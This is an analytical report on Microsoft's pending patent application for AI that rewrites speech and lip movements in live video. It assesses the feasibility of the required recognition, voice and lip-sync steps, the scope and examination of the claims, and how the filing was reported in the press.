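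In 2024, Microsoft researchers generated talking-face videos in real time with VASA-1, which works from one photo and a voice recording. According to The Decoder, it produced up to 40 frames per second with a delay of 0.17 seconds on an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card. Microsoft did not release it because people could use it to make misleading videos of real individuals. VASA-1 would be a poor tool for editing a broadcast because it generates new head movements as well as lip movements.

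Newer systems have surpassed both. *FacEDiT* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2025) inserts, deletes or replaces words in recorded video without training a separate model for each speaker. Other systems now redraw the lips in real footage faster than the footage plays.

### Recognising the words

Researchers usually judge speech recognition by its word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken. *Enabling Streaming User Transcription in Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Models* (2026) lists results for Nemotron-Speech-0.6B, a model that runs 1.12 seconds behind the speaker. Its error rate was 2.3% on clear audiobook recordings and 11.6% on recorded meetings. At 150 words a minute, that is three or four errors a minute for the audiobooks and about 17 for the meetings.

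Many of those errors would do no harm, because the agent would leave most words unchanged anyway. The harm would come when the software misses a swear word or mistakes an innocent word for one.

Transcription is less accurate when the delay is shorter. In the *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026), the English error rate was 13.4% at a delay of 0.4 seconds and 11.8% when the model could use the whole recording. A live system could tolerate this difference, although the test audio was the developer's own. *Voxtral Realtime* (2026) reports that a model covering 13 languages matched the quality of ordinary transcription at a delay of under a second.

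Some recognisers are much quicker still. *X2Streaming-ASR* (2026) reports average waits of 0.012 to 0.085 seconds in English, and *Earlybird* (2026) describes a small model that can predict a word roughly 0.08 seconds before the speaker finishes it. Early prediction would help more with swear words than with idioms, because the agent has to hear an idiom in full.

A more awkward problem is that live speech recognisers show provisional text first and correct it as more speech arrives. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested live dictation services, including ones from Zoom, Deepgram and ElevenLabs, on 106 English messages. The median wait for text was only between 0.36 and 0.84 seconds, but even the quickest service took a median of 5.3 seconds from the start of a message to finalise any of its text, and several finalised nothing until the message was over.

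An agent that waited for final text would therefore use up at least half of a ten-second delay before choosing a word to change. To act sooner, it would have to use provisional text, and the recogniser might then correct a word after the viewer had seen the edit.

Microsoft lists removing stutters as one use, but current speech recognisers handle them poorly. *STEAMROLLER* (2026), which describes a system for turning stuttered speech into fluent speech, reports that recognisers often transcribe repeated syllables as real words. An agent that relied on such a transcript could treat the stutter as part of the sentence and leave it in.

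### Making the new words sound right

Software can already swap words in a recording without human help. *Toward Fine-Grained Speech Inpainting Forensics* (2026) describes a collection of altered recordings in six languages for testing software that detects tampering. The researchers automatically replaced one to three words in each recording with words in a clone of the speaker's voice. The cloning software used the whole original recording as its voice sample, whereas a live system would have only what the speaker had said so far.

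The researchers also kept to fairly easy words. Each had at least three letters and lasted at least 0.15 seconds, and no two were close together. In the mayor's sentence, "damn" would qualify, but "um" is too short and "bite the bullet" is three words in a row.

Producing the audio piece by piece, as a live system would, no longer makes it noticeably worse. The *Fish Audio Drama 3 Technical Report* (2026) gives an error rate of 1.86% for speech the model sent out while still generating the rest, and 1.83% for speech it finished first. The voices matched the original speaker equally well in both cases.

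Fitting new words into the middle of a sentence someone has spoken is harder than generating a whole new one. The same report tests a tool from the speech company Cartesia that fills a gap in a recording and needs the audio on both sides of it. A live system would have to wait a moment for the audio after the gap, which adds to the delay but doesn't rule the method out.

*DarkStream* (2025) gives a rough guide to speed. It describes software that disguises a speaker's voice during live speech, with a total delay of 0.2 seconds on a desktop graphics card. The software keeps the words and changes the voice, the reverse of Microsoft's proposal, but both systems have to generate speech continuously.

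Deletion can be hard for generative software. According to *Edit Content, Preserve Acoustics* (2026), some older speech editors did worst at deletion because they generated extra speech and failed to stop in time. For an "um" with silence on both sides, cutting the sound would be safer than having a model regenerate the sentence.

### Redrawing the lips on real footage

*Lip Forcing* (Cho, Jang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI can redraw lips in live video. Most high-quality systems process a whole clip at once and refine it in dozens of steps. Cho and colleagues trained a model to process video in short chunks, using only the frames received so far and two refinement steps per chunk. The smaller of their two versions produces 31.6 frames per second, slightly more than the 30 common in online video.

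The first frames appear after about 0.3 seconds. The paper gives the unit as milliseconds, but its other numbers make sense only if the unit is seconds. The model also analyses the whole new audio track before it starts. This would work for a replacement phrase, which the system generates in full anyway, but a live translation has no complete track to analyse.

*EfficientSync* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reaches 166 frames per second by a different method. It picks a few sharp frames of the speaker's mouth from the same video and bends them into the new mouth shapes, so the teeth on screen are the speaker's own. In a study with 25 people, participants preferred its picture quality to that of rival systems, though one rival did slightly better on lip sync.

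Among the slower systems, *TBDub* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), from a live-streaming team at the Chinese shopping company Alibaba, runs at 7.1 frames per second. *EditYourself*, which can remove filler words from finished video, takes 225 seconds to render 10 seconds of high-definition footage.

The table shows how long each system would need for the mayor's idiom. The new phrase lasts 39 frames, and five transition frames on each side would bring the total to 49.

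| System | Speed | Chip | Time for 49 frames |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hong and colleagues | 166 frames per second | NVIDIA A100 | 0.3 seconds |
| Cho and colleagues, smaller version | 31.6 frames per second | NVIDIA H100 | 1.6 seconds |
| Cho and colleagues, larger version | 15.1 frames per second | NVIDIA H100 | 3.2 seconds |
| Li and colleagues | 7.1 frames per second | NVIDIA H20 | 6.9 seconds |
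| *EditYourself* | 10 seconds of video in 225 seconds | NVIDIA H100 | About 37 seconds |

The speeds reported by Cho and colleagues and by Li and colleagues leave out the time to find the face and paste the new one back into the picture, so the full process would be slower. Both systems also work on a square of 512 by 512 pixels. The face can be larger than that in a high-definition close-up, so the redrawn part might look softer than the rest.

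The quality of the results is harder to judge. Viewers gave the larger version from Cho and colleagues 4.38 out of 5 for lip sync and 4.32 for naturalness, but that version is too slow for continuous live video, and the study did not include the faster one. Li and colleagues had three people rate 38 clips with more varied head positions, covered mouths and fast movement. Lip Forcing scored 2.18 for lip sync, against 3.85 for Li and colleagues' own system.

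Each team's system did well in that team's own study, and the rating scales differed slightly, so neither score is neutral. But the second set of clips looks more like live television, so 4.38 is a rather optimistic guide to how a broadcast would look.

A system can evidently learn to score well on automatic tests of lip sync without convincing people. Researchers often use a program called SyncNet to measure how well mouth movements match the sound. In the tests by Li and colleagues, an older system called LatentSync got the best SyncNet score, better even than real footage, but human raters gave it the lowest mark for lip sync, 1.91 out of 5.

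Kim and colleagues test the joins between real and altered footage more directly than any of these studies. They made 250 test edits, most of them replacements or insertions of four to ten words. Thirty people ranked samples of the results against three lip-sync systems, and the new system's average rank was 1.2 out of 4, both overall and for the smoothness of the joins. The other three systems were not designed for this job, so the margin is better evidence that a dedicated method helps than that viewers would be fooled. The method also needs footage from after the edit, as Descript's jump-cut model does.

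### Translating as the speaker talks

A live translation system has to decide when to start speaking. The simplest rule is to stay a fixed number of words behind the speaker. *All In Good Time* (2026) points out that such rules can make the system speak before it has heard enough of the sentence, which lowers translation quality. This could happen with the politician's German sentence because its verb comes at the end.

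*DIAL-S2ST* (2026) describes four open-source translation systems, each with a different method for timing its output. StreamSpeech changes its delay by processing longer or shorter pieces of audio, and Seamless releases each bit of translated text once a score passes a threshold. Hibiki learned its timing from examples that matched words in the two languages. Its successor, Hibiki-Zero, learned through trial and error to balance speed against quality.

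Waiting also causes problems. According to *NaturalFlow* (2026), live translation systems tend to leave disruptive silences between stretches of speech. These are merely annoying in an audio translation, but if the system also redrew the lips, the speaker would appear with a closed mouth mid-sentence while their hands kept gesturing.

At least one group has combined live translation with lip sync for video calls. *Asynchronous Pipeline Parallelism for Real-Time Multilingual Lip Synchronization in Video Communication Systems* (2025) describes a system that finds the speaker's face during translation, so the frames are ready when the new audio arrives. The system can store 10 seconds of video, the same as the longest delay in Microsoft's range, and keeps sound and picture within 0.04 seconds of each other.

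### What people can already use

Several parts of such a system already exist as products, and some work live. Besides the dictation services, Microsoft Teams and Google Meet offer spoken interpretation during meetings. TechSpot notes that live face swapping is already popular with scammers, so altering a face during a call no longer requires a research lab.

Most tools for changing a speaker's words need a finished recording. Descript's software for redrawing mouths and hiding jump cuts is one example. *TalkLess* (2025), a research tool, also works on recorded speech, which it shortens by removing fillers and less important passages. Users can then listen to the result and restore any word they want to keep.

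### Adding up the delays

The measured speeds make it possible to replace most of the invented timings for the mayor's idiom with real ones.

| Step | Seconds | Where the figure comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The mayor says "bite the bullet" | 0.8 | The invented example |
| The system recognises the words | 1.1 | Nemotron-Speech-0.6B |
| The agent marks the idiom and the system chooses new words | 0.5 | An assumption |
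| The system generates the new audio | 0.2 | *DarkStream*, for a related task |
| The system redraws 49 frames | 1.6 | Cho and colleagues, smaller version |
| Total | 4.2 | |

This total is well within Microsoft's range, though the figures come from separate tests on different machines. Some steps would take longer in practice. For instance, the 1.1 seconds for recognition covers only the audio the model waits for, and *Pushing the Limits of On-Device Streaming ASR* (2026) explains that computing time is additional. The voice figure is the least reliable, but even if that step took ten times as long, the total would be only 6 seconds.

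Using a recogniser with a 0.4-second lag and the faster lip system from Hong and colleagues would cut the total delay to 2.2 seconds. The low end of Microsoft's range looks unrealistic for a phrase like this, because the mayor takes 0.8 seconds to say it. One second might be enough to bleep a single swear word, but probably not to replace it and redraw the lips.

The slower system from Li and colleagues would bring the total to 9.5 seconds. It could barely finish one edit in time, and the edit to a second idiom a few seconds later would miss the deadline.

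For translation, if the system waited for the German politician's whole 3.5-second sentence, recognition, translation and the new voice would add about 1.8 seconds, assuming they took as long as in the table. The first redrawn frames would add another 0.3, for a total delay of about 5.6 seconds. The system would then have to redraw frames as fast as they arrived for the rest of the broadcast. At 31.6 frames per second, it would barely keep up with a 30-frame-per-second stream and would fall behind on a sports broadcast at 50 or 60.

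Video length alone seems less of an obstacle. *VidDub* (2026) reports that its model kept the lips in sync throughout twenty one-minute videos with replaced speech. The model processes 81 frames at a time, or about three seconds of ordinary video, so a live version would have to collect those frames before processing them.

### Where it would go wrong

Lip redrawing is the weakest part because it depends heavily on the shot. In *LiveSync*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ten systems and found that several produced no output for some faces in profile or partly out of sight. Kim and colleagues report that their system can also fail when a speaker turns side-on, covers much of their face or moves their head quickly.

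Li and colleagues found similar problems when they tried an earlier system on live-stream recordings. The system also had trouble with cuts between cameras and with small faces, where the teeth and lips blurred. The mouth could move late or jump where one stretch of speech met another, and in severe cases the system failed to produce the segment. Every replacement in Microsoft's system has two such joins, one at each end.

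Most of these difficulties don't arise with a newsreader in a studio. Several can arise in one sentence from a politician at an outdoor rally who turns from side to side behind a row of microphones. The system could skip edits when the shot looked too difficult, but viewers would then hear some of the words their settings were supposed to remove.

Changing the words and the lip movements are both harder when there are several speakers. The 11.6% error rate for meetings gives a rough idea of how accurate speech recognition is when people talk informally and interrupt one another. The system must also work out which person on screen is speaking, or it will redraw the wrong person's lips.

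Matching the new audio to the background noise is a particular problem. *Instance-Specific Test-Time Training for Speech Editing in the Wild* (2025) handles difficult recordings by training the editing model a little further on each clip before editing it. At a live event, the system could at best train on the previous few minutes, and that would help less if the noise changed.

Phones could handle some of the work. The *Earlybird* recogniser is tiny by current standards, with 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). *DarkStream* runs about four times faster than live speech on an ordinary processor. Redrawing the lips is again the difficult part, because every speed in the lip-redrawing table was measured on a data-centre chip. The smaller version from Cho and colleagues also needs almost 9 gigabytes of memory, more than many phones have in total.

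The system from Hong and colleagues is a better candidate, at about 0.7 gigabytes. If a phone ran it at a tenth of the data-centre chip's speed, it would produce about 17 frames per second. That is too slow to translate a whole speech, but it would redraw the frames for the mayor's idiom in about three seconds.

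## What the claims cover and where the examination stands

Microsoft's claims cover particular combinations of steps, so a rival that changes speech in live video would not necessarily infringe them. Patentlyze describes two independent claims, with claim 1 covering the replacement of words according to a viewer's profile and the other covering translation.

There may be a third independent claim, since the US patent office's basic fees cover up to three and applicants often claim the same invention as both a method and a machine. But neither Patentlyze nor TechSpot mentions a third, or any claim to editing finished recordings. Microsoft describes editing recordings first in the summary on Justia but leaves it out of the title and abstract, so the company may be seeking protection for it in a separate application.

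### The parts of claim 1

Patentlyze quotes only the step of claim 1 in which the agent chooses the words. The other rows of this table are based on Patentlyze's explanation and Microsoft's abstract, so the full claim may contain further conditions.

| What claim 1 requires | A product that would fall outside it |
| --- | --- |
| Live video with its audio | A service that edits finished films |
| An AI agent that picks out words in the live audio | A human operator with a bleep button |
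| Rules and a viewer profile, both used to pick the words | A filter that treats the whole audience alike |
| Generative AI that replaces the words in both sound and picture within seconds | A live radio app that changes only the sound |
| Altered sound and picture just before and after each replacement | A system that leaves an abrupt cut at each join |

If the office granted claim 1 as filed, a product would have to match every row to infringe it. A parental-control app would probably infringe if it used a child's age to pick out swear words in live streams, replaced them, redrew the speaker's lips and smoothed the joins. An app that only muted those words would not infringe. Adding features rarely avoids infringement, because US claims normally list the minimum a product must include. The first app would probably still infringe if it also displayed a notice that AI had edited the speech.

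People would probably most welcome using the software to cut an "um", but claim 1 may not cover that. The claim requires replacement words, and deleting an "um" and closing the gap doesn't supply any. Microsoft could argue that a short silence counts as a replacement, or a dependent claim might deal with deletion.

TechSpot writes that claim 1 could also support instant fact-checking, but this is true only if the corrections depend on the viewer. A broadcaster that changed the mayor's "forty million" to "sixty million" for everyone would not be using a profile. The Lisbon parent's fact-checking switch is a harder case, because a court would have to decide whether one setting in an account is part of a "profile".

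Broad terms such as "profile" and "AI agent" would help a patent cover rivals' products, but they also make it harder for Microsoft to get the claims approved. US examiners give claim terms their broadest reasonable meaning. If "AI agent" can mean any software that decides which words to change, an examiner can find one described in much older documents.

If claim 1 covers a method, US courts would generally find direct infringement only if one party carried out every step or was responsible for the steps others carried out. Direct infringement could therefore be harder to establish if a streaming service chose the words and another firm's phone app redrew the lips.

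### The translation claim

The translation claim also requires both a viewer profile and a change to the video image. The AI audio translation on YouTube that TechSpot mentions would fall outside the claim because it does not change the speaker's lip movements. A television channel that dubbed a live speech into Spanish for its entire audience would also fall outside it, even with perfect lip movements, because the channel would not check viewers' profiles.

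It is less clear whether the claims cover a button marked "translate". A viewer who presses it has chosen a language for one video, and Microsoft would have to persuade a court that this choice amounts to a profile.

Patentlyze's breakdown of the claims mentions lips only for translation. It describes claim 1 as replacing words in "both the audio and the video", which presumably means redrawing the mouth, since speech is otherwise invisible. But if claim 1 itself doesn't mention lips, Microsoft could try to apply it to a product that changed the audio and the on-screen captions but not the mouth.

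### The claim that keeps the original

In machine learning, "ground truth" usually means the correct answers that engineers use to check a model's output. Microsoft uses the term for the unaltered recording.

Patentlyze and TechSpot disagree about which claims require the original to be kept. Patentlyze says a single dependent claim does. TechSpot says the translation system keeps the original, "unlike the first claim", which suggests that every product covered by the translation claim would have to keep it.

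Patentlyze and TechSpot could be describing the same sentence. If the dependent claim refers back to the translation claim, Patentlyze is right about its status and TechSpot is right about its subject. This is the most likely explanation, though the two articles don't confirm it. Patentlyze is the better guide to the status because it distinguishes independent from dependent claims and twice gives the number as one.

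The status matters because a dependent claim has to add something to the claim it depends on. If a dependent claim adds only the condition that the system keep the original, courts presume that the broader translation claim doesn't require it. On Patentlyze's account, a rival could delete every original recording and still infringe either independent claim. On both accounts, claim 1 does not require the system to keep the original.

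Microsoft could keep every original recording in a product of its own even if no claim mentioned doing so. Keeping the originals would not necessarily make them available to viewers, and neither article says that viewers could play the original or compare it with the edited version.

### The first rejection

Patentlyze lists the application's status as "Examiner raised objections; the company can respond", dated July 29, 2026, but says elsewhere on the page that the first review rejected the claims as filed. In US patent law, a rejection means that the examiner considers a claim unpatentable, while an objection concerns its form, such as a drafting error. Rejection is the more serious of the two and probably the more accurate description here.

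A first rejection is common. The USPTO tells inventors who receive one that the examiner considers the application "not yet ready for allowance", but that they may still have a good idea they can patent. Patentlyze also calls the rejection routine and says amendments usually follow.

The examiner, Gelek Topgyal, has worked at the patent office for 21 years. According to Patent Bots' *Examiner Topgyal Gelek W*, a page of statistics based on 205 of Topgyal's past cases, applicants have a 63% chance of getting a patent within three years of the first office action, a formal letter from the examiner. Topgyal ranks as somewhat harder than average, in the 69th percentile for difficulty, and issues an average of 2.0 office actions per granted patent, compared with 1.4 in the same unit.

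A second letter would therefore be unsurprising even if Microsoft eventually succeeds. The 63% figure is only a rough starting point, because it covers many different inventions and counts every granted patent as a success, however much the applicant had to narrow the claims.

Under the USPTO's rules, the examiner had to give reasons for the rejection and supply information to help Microsoft judge whether to continue. The public can request or look up the rejection letter now that the office has published the application. Neither Patentlyze nor TechSpot reports the letter's contents, so their coverage doesn't show whether the examiner found the whole invention in one earlier document, combined several, or objected to something else.

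### Novelty, obviousness and other possible grounds

The novelty rule bars a patent on anything that was public before the filing date, whether in a patent, a publication, a product on sale or some other form. To reject a claim for lack of novelty, an examiner must find all of its elements in a single earlier source. Prosecution Insights, a website that carries examiners' letters, has an example from an unrelated application for conference-call equipment, in which the examiner rejected 10 or more claims based on one earlier patent.

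The cutoff date for work that can count against Microsoft's application is April 29, 2025, unless the company can rely on an earlier filing. The Stanford algorithm from 2019 and Microsoft's own VASA-1 from 2024 are early enough to count, but the fast lip-redrawing systems that Cho and colleagues and Hong and colleagues described in 2026 came too late.

Obviousness is a broader test because an examiner can combine several earlier sources and ask whether the invention would have been obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field. Prosecution Insights also has a letter in which an examiner rejected the main claim of an application for software that uses generative AI to make storyboards. The examiner combined two earlier patent applications, neither of which had to contain the whole invention.

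To reject a claim as obvious, an examiner who finds its elements in earlier work must also show why a skilled person would have combined them before the filing date, without having read Microsoft's application. The US Supreme Court made this easier to show in 2007, when it held in *KSR v. Teleflex* that a combination of familiar elements is likely to be obvious if it only yields predictable results.

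US law also bars patents on abstract ideas. In a third letter on Prosecution Insights, an examiner rejected all 20 claims for a system that replaces corrupted speech with synthetic speech in time with the person's mouth movements, calling them an abstract idea "without significantly more". An examiner could make a similar argument about Microsoft's agent, since a human censor with a list of rules can also decide which words to change. Redrawing live video is much harder to describe as something people do in their heads, but the letter shows that claims linked to mouth movements can still be rejected as abstract.

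Vague wording is another possible problem. Microsoft's abstract refers to "smooth transitions", and people can disagree about what is smooth. "Near-real-time" would be just as vague if Microsoft didn't define it in seconds.

### Microsoft's earlier patents and applications

An applicant's own older patents can count against a new claim. Three of Microsoft's earlier filings contain much of what claim 1 combines, but neither Patentlyze nor TechSpot reports that the examiner cited any of them.

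The closest patent covers automatic censorship of broadcast audio. Microsoft applied for it in 2004 and received it in 2008. Simpson (2008) explained in *Microsoft Gets Patent for Patently Offensive Audio Content* that the system could build an acceptable word from sounds the speaker had already made, so the replacement would seem to be in the speaker's own voice. To replace "damn" with "darn", it could reuse a "d", an "ar" and an "n" from earlier in the broadcast. The system could work on live or stored audio, and Simpson mentions multiplayer games as a use because a human censor can't follow so many people talking at once.

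Simpson's patent covers live detection, live replacement and an imitation of the speaker's voice, and it predates the new application by two decades. Its degree of censorship depends on the target audience and the event, not on the individual viewer, and it deals only with sound. The new application also alters the picture, uses the viewer's profile and covers a much longer list of words to change.

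The second is US patent 7,133,535, on lip movements. Microsoft Research's web listing for it, *System and Method for Real Time Lip Synchronization* (2017), gives its date as December 2002. The patented system animates a sketched face to match a voice, with no noticeable delay. It first learns from video which sequences of sounds go with which sequences of face shapes. For a new voice, it reuses stretches of that video where the sounds are similar, which reduces jumps from one face to the next. It works directly from the sound without identifying individual speech sounds, so it can handle any language.

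A sketched face is much easier to animate than a mayor on television, because viewers don't expect a sketch to have accurate teeth. The system also doesn't choose or replace words, since it only follows the voice it receives. The new application adds the editing of a real person's speech and of the footage of them speaking.

Microsoft's later dubbing application is closer in how it treats the viewer. According to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft wants to let you dub videos using your own voice*, the system would model the user's voice and use it to replace the voices in a film or programme. It could also translate the dialogue, and it would remove background noise by using the different channels of a surround-sound system to separate the noise from the speech.

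That system adapts the audio to one person, but its purpose is to let viewers hear themselves in place of the actors. They would almost certainly notice the change, whereas claim 1 covers replacements with disguised joins. MSPoweruser does not mention live events or altered lip movements, which the new application adds.

None of the three, as these sources describe them, contains everything in claim 1, so the novelty case against it looks weak unless the examiner found something closer. Obviousness is a bigger threat, because the 2008 patent describes live word replacement and the Stanford algorithm produces altered footage with blended joins. Using a viewer's age to decide which swear words to remove adds little, since age-based parental controls were familiar long before 2025.

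Microsoft's best reply is probably that live editing poses a technical problem beyond speed. The Stanford software could search through finished footage, while a live system has to join its new frames to video the camera has only just recorded. That difference is real, but by Patentlyze's account, claim 1 calls for smooth joins within seconds without specifying how to make them. A claim to a particular way of making the joins in time would be easier to defend, but also easier for rivals to avoid.

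### What Microsoft can do next

Applicants normally have three months to answer a rejection and can pay to extend that to six. If the office sent the rejection on July 29, 2026, the first deadline was October 29, the day the application became public, and the final one is January 29, 2027. On October 30, Patentlyze still listed the application as open to a reply. If Microsoft misses the final deadline, the office would normally treat the application as abandoned.

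In its reply, Microsoft can argue that the examiner is wrong, change the claims, or both. It could, for example, limit claim 1 to augmented reality glasses or add the condition that the system keeps the original recording. Moving that condition into an independent claim would limit the claim to products that meet it. That change probably wouldn't be enough on its own, because video producers ordinarily keep an unedited master copy.

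Microsoft can't add new technical material to the application at this stage. If the original description explains how to handle a speaker who turns away from the camera, Microsoft can put that explanation into a claim. If not, it would need a new application with a later filing date, and the examiner could then use research from 2026 against it.

The examiner may accept the reply and allow the patent, or reject the claims again. A second rejection is usually called "final", but applicants can still pay for another round of examination or appeal to a board within the patent office. They can also file a related application with different claims and keep the original filing date, if the first application is still pending and already describes what the new claims cover.

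Microsoft could also decide that a narrow patent isn't worth the expense and abandon the application. The published application would still count as prior art from October 29, 2026, so examiners could cite it against later attempts to patent the same idea, including Microsoft's own.

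## How the filing was reported and what Microsoft has said

Most later coverage retells one of two articles. Patentlyze described the application on October 30, 2026, the day after the patent office published it, and Dupré wrote about it for Futurism on November 1. Neither Microsoft nor any outside expert appears to have commented on the application.

### How the story spread

Patentlyze gave most of the facts needed to check the later reports, including the filing date, the examiner's first rejection and part of claim 1. It presented the system mainly as a convenience for people who have sat through talks full of "um" and "you know". Near the end, it warned that the same tool can change what a speaker appears to say.

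Dupré credited Patentlyze with spotting the application, but also linked to the patent office's copy and quoted from it. Dupré cited "y'all", "bite the bullet" and "insensitive words", which was more specific than Patentlyze's general mention of slang and offensive words. Dupré also changed the emphasis by discussing the system alongside deepfakes and disinformation. Futurism has run the article under two subheadings, one a joke about "a new kind of filter" and the other a prediction that people would abuse such a system almost immediately.

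The story reached China within a day. Sina's *直播不再真实？* (2026), whose title asks whether livestreams are no longer real, reposts an article by Huanqiu, the website of the state-run newspaper Global Times. NetEase, another Chinese portal, had published *直播不再真实？* (2026) under the same headline 14 minutes earlier, so the two are probably not separate reports. Huanqiu took its facts from Futurism. It cautioned that a patent application is not a product, and that anyone releasing such a system would first need ways to verify and disclose the edits.

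El Khyat (2026) published one of the more careful accounts, *Microsoft's new AI patent could put words in your mouth. Literally*, in the Moroccan newspaper La Nouvelle Tribune on November 4. El Khyat described a newly published application, gave the correct publication date, and wrote that nothing confirmed a working commercial version. El Khyat also gave the example of an English lecture that a viewer sees and hears in French or Arabic, and asked how long people can keep treating video as strong evidence of what someone said. The next day, IBTimes UK added concerns about privacy and censorship.

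Two more reports appeared on November 7. TechSpot did the most new analysis, comparing the two independent claims and suggesting that scammers could use the technology. *Microsoft patent proposes AI tool to rewrite speech in live broadcasts* (2026), from the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24, briefly retells Dupré's article and credits Futurism with the concern that people who filter out unwanted words could end up in personalised "information bubbles".

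On November 9, the Chinese technology site DoNews published *微软申请AI实时语音唇动同步修改专利* (2026), a one-paragraph brief with a notice that an AI model had written it. On November 22, Mark published the fullest description of the system since Dupré's, including the spoken summaries and the changes of camera angle. Mark listed as sources the text on Justia and articles from the technology sites TechPowerUp and Tbreak.

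### Where the reports went wrong

| Outlet | What it reported | What the record shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dupré | "Microsoft Patents", in the headline | Microsoft has applied for a patent but does not have one |
| Dupré and TechSpot | Microsoft filed only recently | Microsoft filed on April 29, 2025 |
| bdnews24 | Viewers "could soon" filter live streams | Microsoft has not announced a product |
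| bdnews24 and Sina | The system keeps the original recording to guard against misuse | On Patentlyze's account, only one dependent claim requires the original |
| DoNews | The examiner rejected some of the claims | Patentlyze reports that the examiner rejected the claims as filed, and mentions no exceptions |

The most serious error is calling the application a patent in headlines, because this implies that Microsoft has a right it doesn't have, and many people see only the headline. Even the careful reports used this shorthand in their headlines. El Khyat wrote "new AI patent" above an article that correctly described an application, and Patentlyze wrote "Files Patent".

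The dates were easy to check, since Dupré and TechSpot both link to Patentlyze, which gives the filing date just above its headline. The AI-written brief from DoNews got the date right.

The mistake about the original recording is harder to spot. Huanqiu and bdnews24 both present the stored original as Microsoft's answer to the risk of abuse. Both were retelling Dupré's article, which is probably the source of the claim. Readers would reasonably conclude that every version of the system has this safeguard.

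Dupré writes that the patent "claims" the system could eliminate mumbled, misused or offensive words. Dupré uses the verb in its everyday sense, which could also mislead readers who have just learned what a patent claim is. Patentlyze says the filing lists the same kinds of words, but does not include them in its account of the two independent claims.

The reports also differ on who would control the edits, which affects how alarming the system sounds. In three of them, the viewer asks for the edits. Patentlyze refers to a profile "you set up", Dupré to viewers who avoid hearing what they don't want to hear, and bdnews24 to filtering by "personal preferences". TechSpot instead warns that people could watch an edited stream without realising it. Microsoft leaves open who fills in the profile, so the first three reports make the viewer's choice sound more certain than it is.

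### What Microsoft has said

Dupré asked Microsoft for comment and reported on November 1 that the company had not immediately responded. Huanqiu wrote the next day that Microsoft had still not commented publicly, though Huanqiu may have been repeating Futurism's report. On November 22, Mark wrote that the company had announced no plans to release the technology. No later statement had surfaced by early December.

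TechSpot seems to contradict this. The summary at the top of its article includes the words "Microsoft says" before the claim that the patent is only for cleaning up and translating broadcasts. But TechSpot quotes no spokesperson and mentions no contact with Microsoft, and its source for the application is Patentlyze. The sentence is almost certainly TechSpot's interpretation of the filing rather than a company statement. In the filing, Microsoft does complain about filler words and seek protection for translation.

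The word "only" is wrong even as an interpretation, because Microsoft's list includes other uses. TechSpot reports later in the same article that the system could censor profanity and replace words based on internet searches. The sentence therefore can't be taken as an assurance from Microsoft that it would preserve a speaker's meaning.

Microsoft came closest to taking a relevant position in 2024, when it held back its talking-face system VASA-1 for fear of misuse. *Microsoft teases lifelike avatar AI tech*, an AFP story in the Philippine newspaper Inquirer, quoted a statement opposing "any behavior to create misleading or harmful" content. People at Microsoft had therefore thought about the danger a year before the company filed the application, but it is unclear from the statement how they would apply the principle to a broadcast in which the software changes one word.

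### Who else has commented

No named expert, broadcaster, disability group or lawmaker appears to have commented publicly on the application. Huanqiu refers to a debate in the industry and to worries among outsiders but names no one. TechSpot, El Khyat, bdnews24 and Mark quote nobody. The criticisms in the coverage (deception, censorship, fraud, loss of privacy and information bubbles) therefore come mainly from journalists.

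The criticisms may still be right, but the coverage leaves gaps. Dupré and bdnews24 both mention removing stutters, but neither quotes a person who stutters on whether they would want this or would mind a viewer switching it on without asking them. Broadcasters could say whether they would allow a phone app to change their presenters' words, and interpreters could judge the translation mode.

The lack of comment may reflect how little attention the application received. TechSpot's article had drawn 14 reader comments, and few people with a professional interest have reason to respond to an application that an examiner has rejected, for technology that Microsoft has not promised to use.

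### What a filing shows about a company's plans

TechSpot concedes that patents don't always become products, but argues that frequent filings from Microsoft, Sony and others demonstrate "strong interest in real-time AI editing". The argument has some merit, since applications cost money and a company that files several on the same subject is probably doing so deliberately. Microsoft's earlier filings on censoring audio, animating lips and dubbing films support the argument better than TechSpot's own examples do.

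Those examples are mostly about video games. According to TechSpot, Microsoft sought protection in July 2026 for software that rewrites a game's code to add content based on how someone plays. The Sony filings cover predicting a game's next frames and a player's next button press, and having AI fill in for a player who steps away. All of them use AI to change something as it happens, but a company could want these features without wanting to change what a politician says on television.

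Patentlyze counts the application as the sixth Microsoft filing it has tracked in what it calls the "AI photo editing race". Photo editing is a much broader subject than live speech, and Microsoft files a great many applications, so six is not a large number.

A better test is what happened to an earlier Microsoft patent that alarmed people. Snopes' *Did Microsoft Patent a Chatbot That Lets Users Talk to the Dead?* reports that in December 2020 the patent office granted Microsoft a patent on a chatbot that imitates a specific person, living or dead, who could be a friend, a relative, a celebrity or a historical figure. *Microsoft receive digital afterlife AI patent*, in Insights, a magazine of the Uniting Church in Australia, adds that users could make a chatbot of themselves.

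The software would learn from images, social media posts, messages, voice recordings and letters the person had left behind, according to ABC 17 News' *Microsoft patented a chatbot that would let you talk to dead people*. IPWatchdog (2021), a patent news site, quotes a passage on copying the person's style, tone, voice, typical sentence length, interests and opinions. If the personal material was not enough, the system could draw on what other people thought of the person, according to Hackread's *Microsoft patent reveals chatbot to talk to dead people*.

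Biometric Update's *Absolutely need to have the last word?* noted that companies were already selling much of the biometric technology needed for at least a rough version of this. It also raised a worry, similar to those of 2026, that a chatbot able to answer naturally in someone's voice would remove one of the clues people use to recognise a fake.

Coverage of Microsoft's chatbot patent also contained some of the same errors. Inquirer Technology's *Black Mirror?* (January 16, 2021) reported that Microsoft was planning to "resurrect" dead loved ones as chatbots and had filed the patent the month before. Microsoft filed the application in April 2017, according to Hackread, and received the patent in December 2020.

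This time, a named Microsoft manager responded when Tim O'Brien, the company's general manager of AI programs, wrote on Twitter on January 22, 2021, that there was "no plan for this". O'Brien joked about looking for ideas on the patent office's website if the dystopian television series *Black Mirror* ever offered a writing job. In another tweet, O'Brien agreed with users that the idea was disturbing. ABC 17 News combined the two remarks in a headline that called the chatbot too disturbing for production, but O'Brien did not give that as the reason in the quoted tweets.

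Futurism covered the chatbot patent much more calmly than the new application. It reported O'Brien's tweets and said that, as with most bizarre technology patents in the news, there was an "extremely low chance" that Microsoft's engineers would ever build the chatbot.

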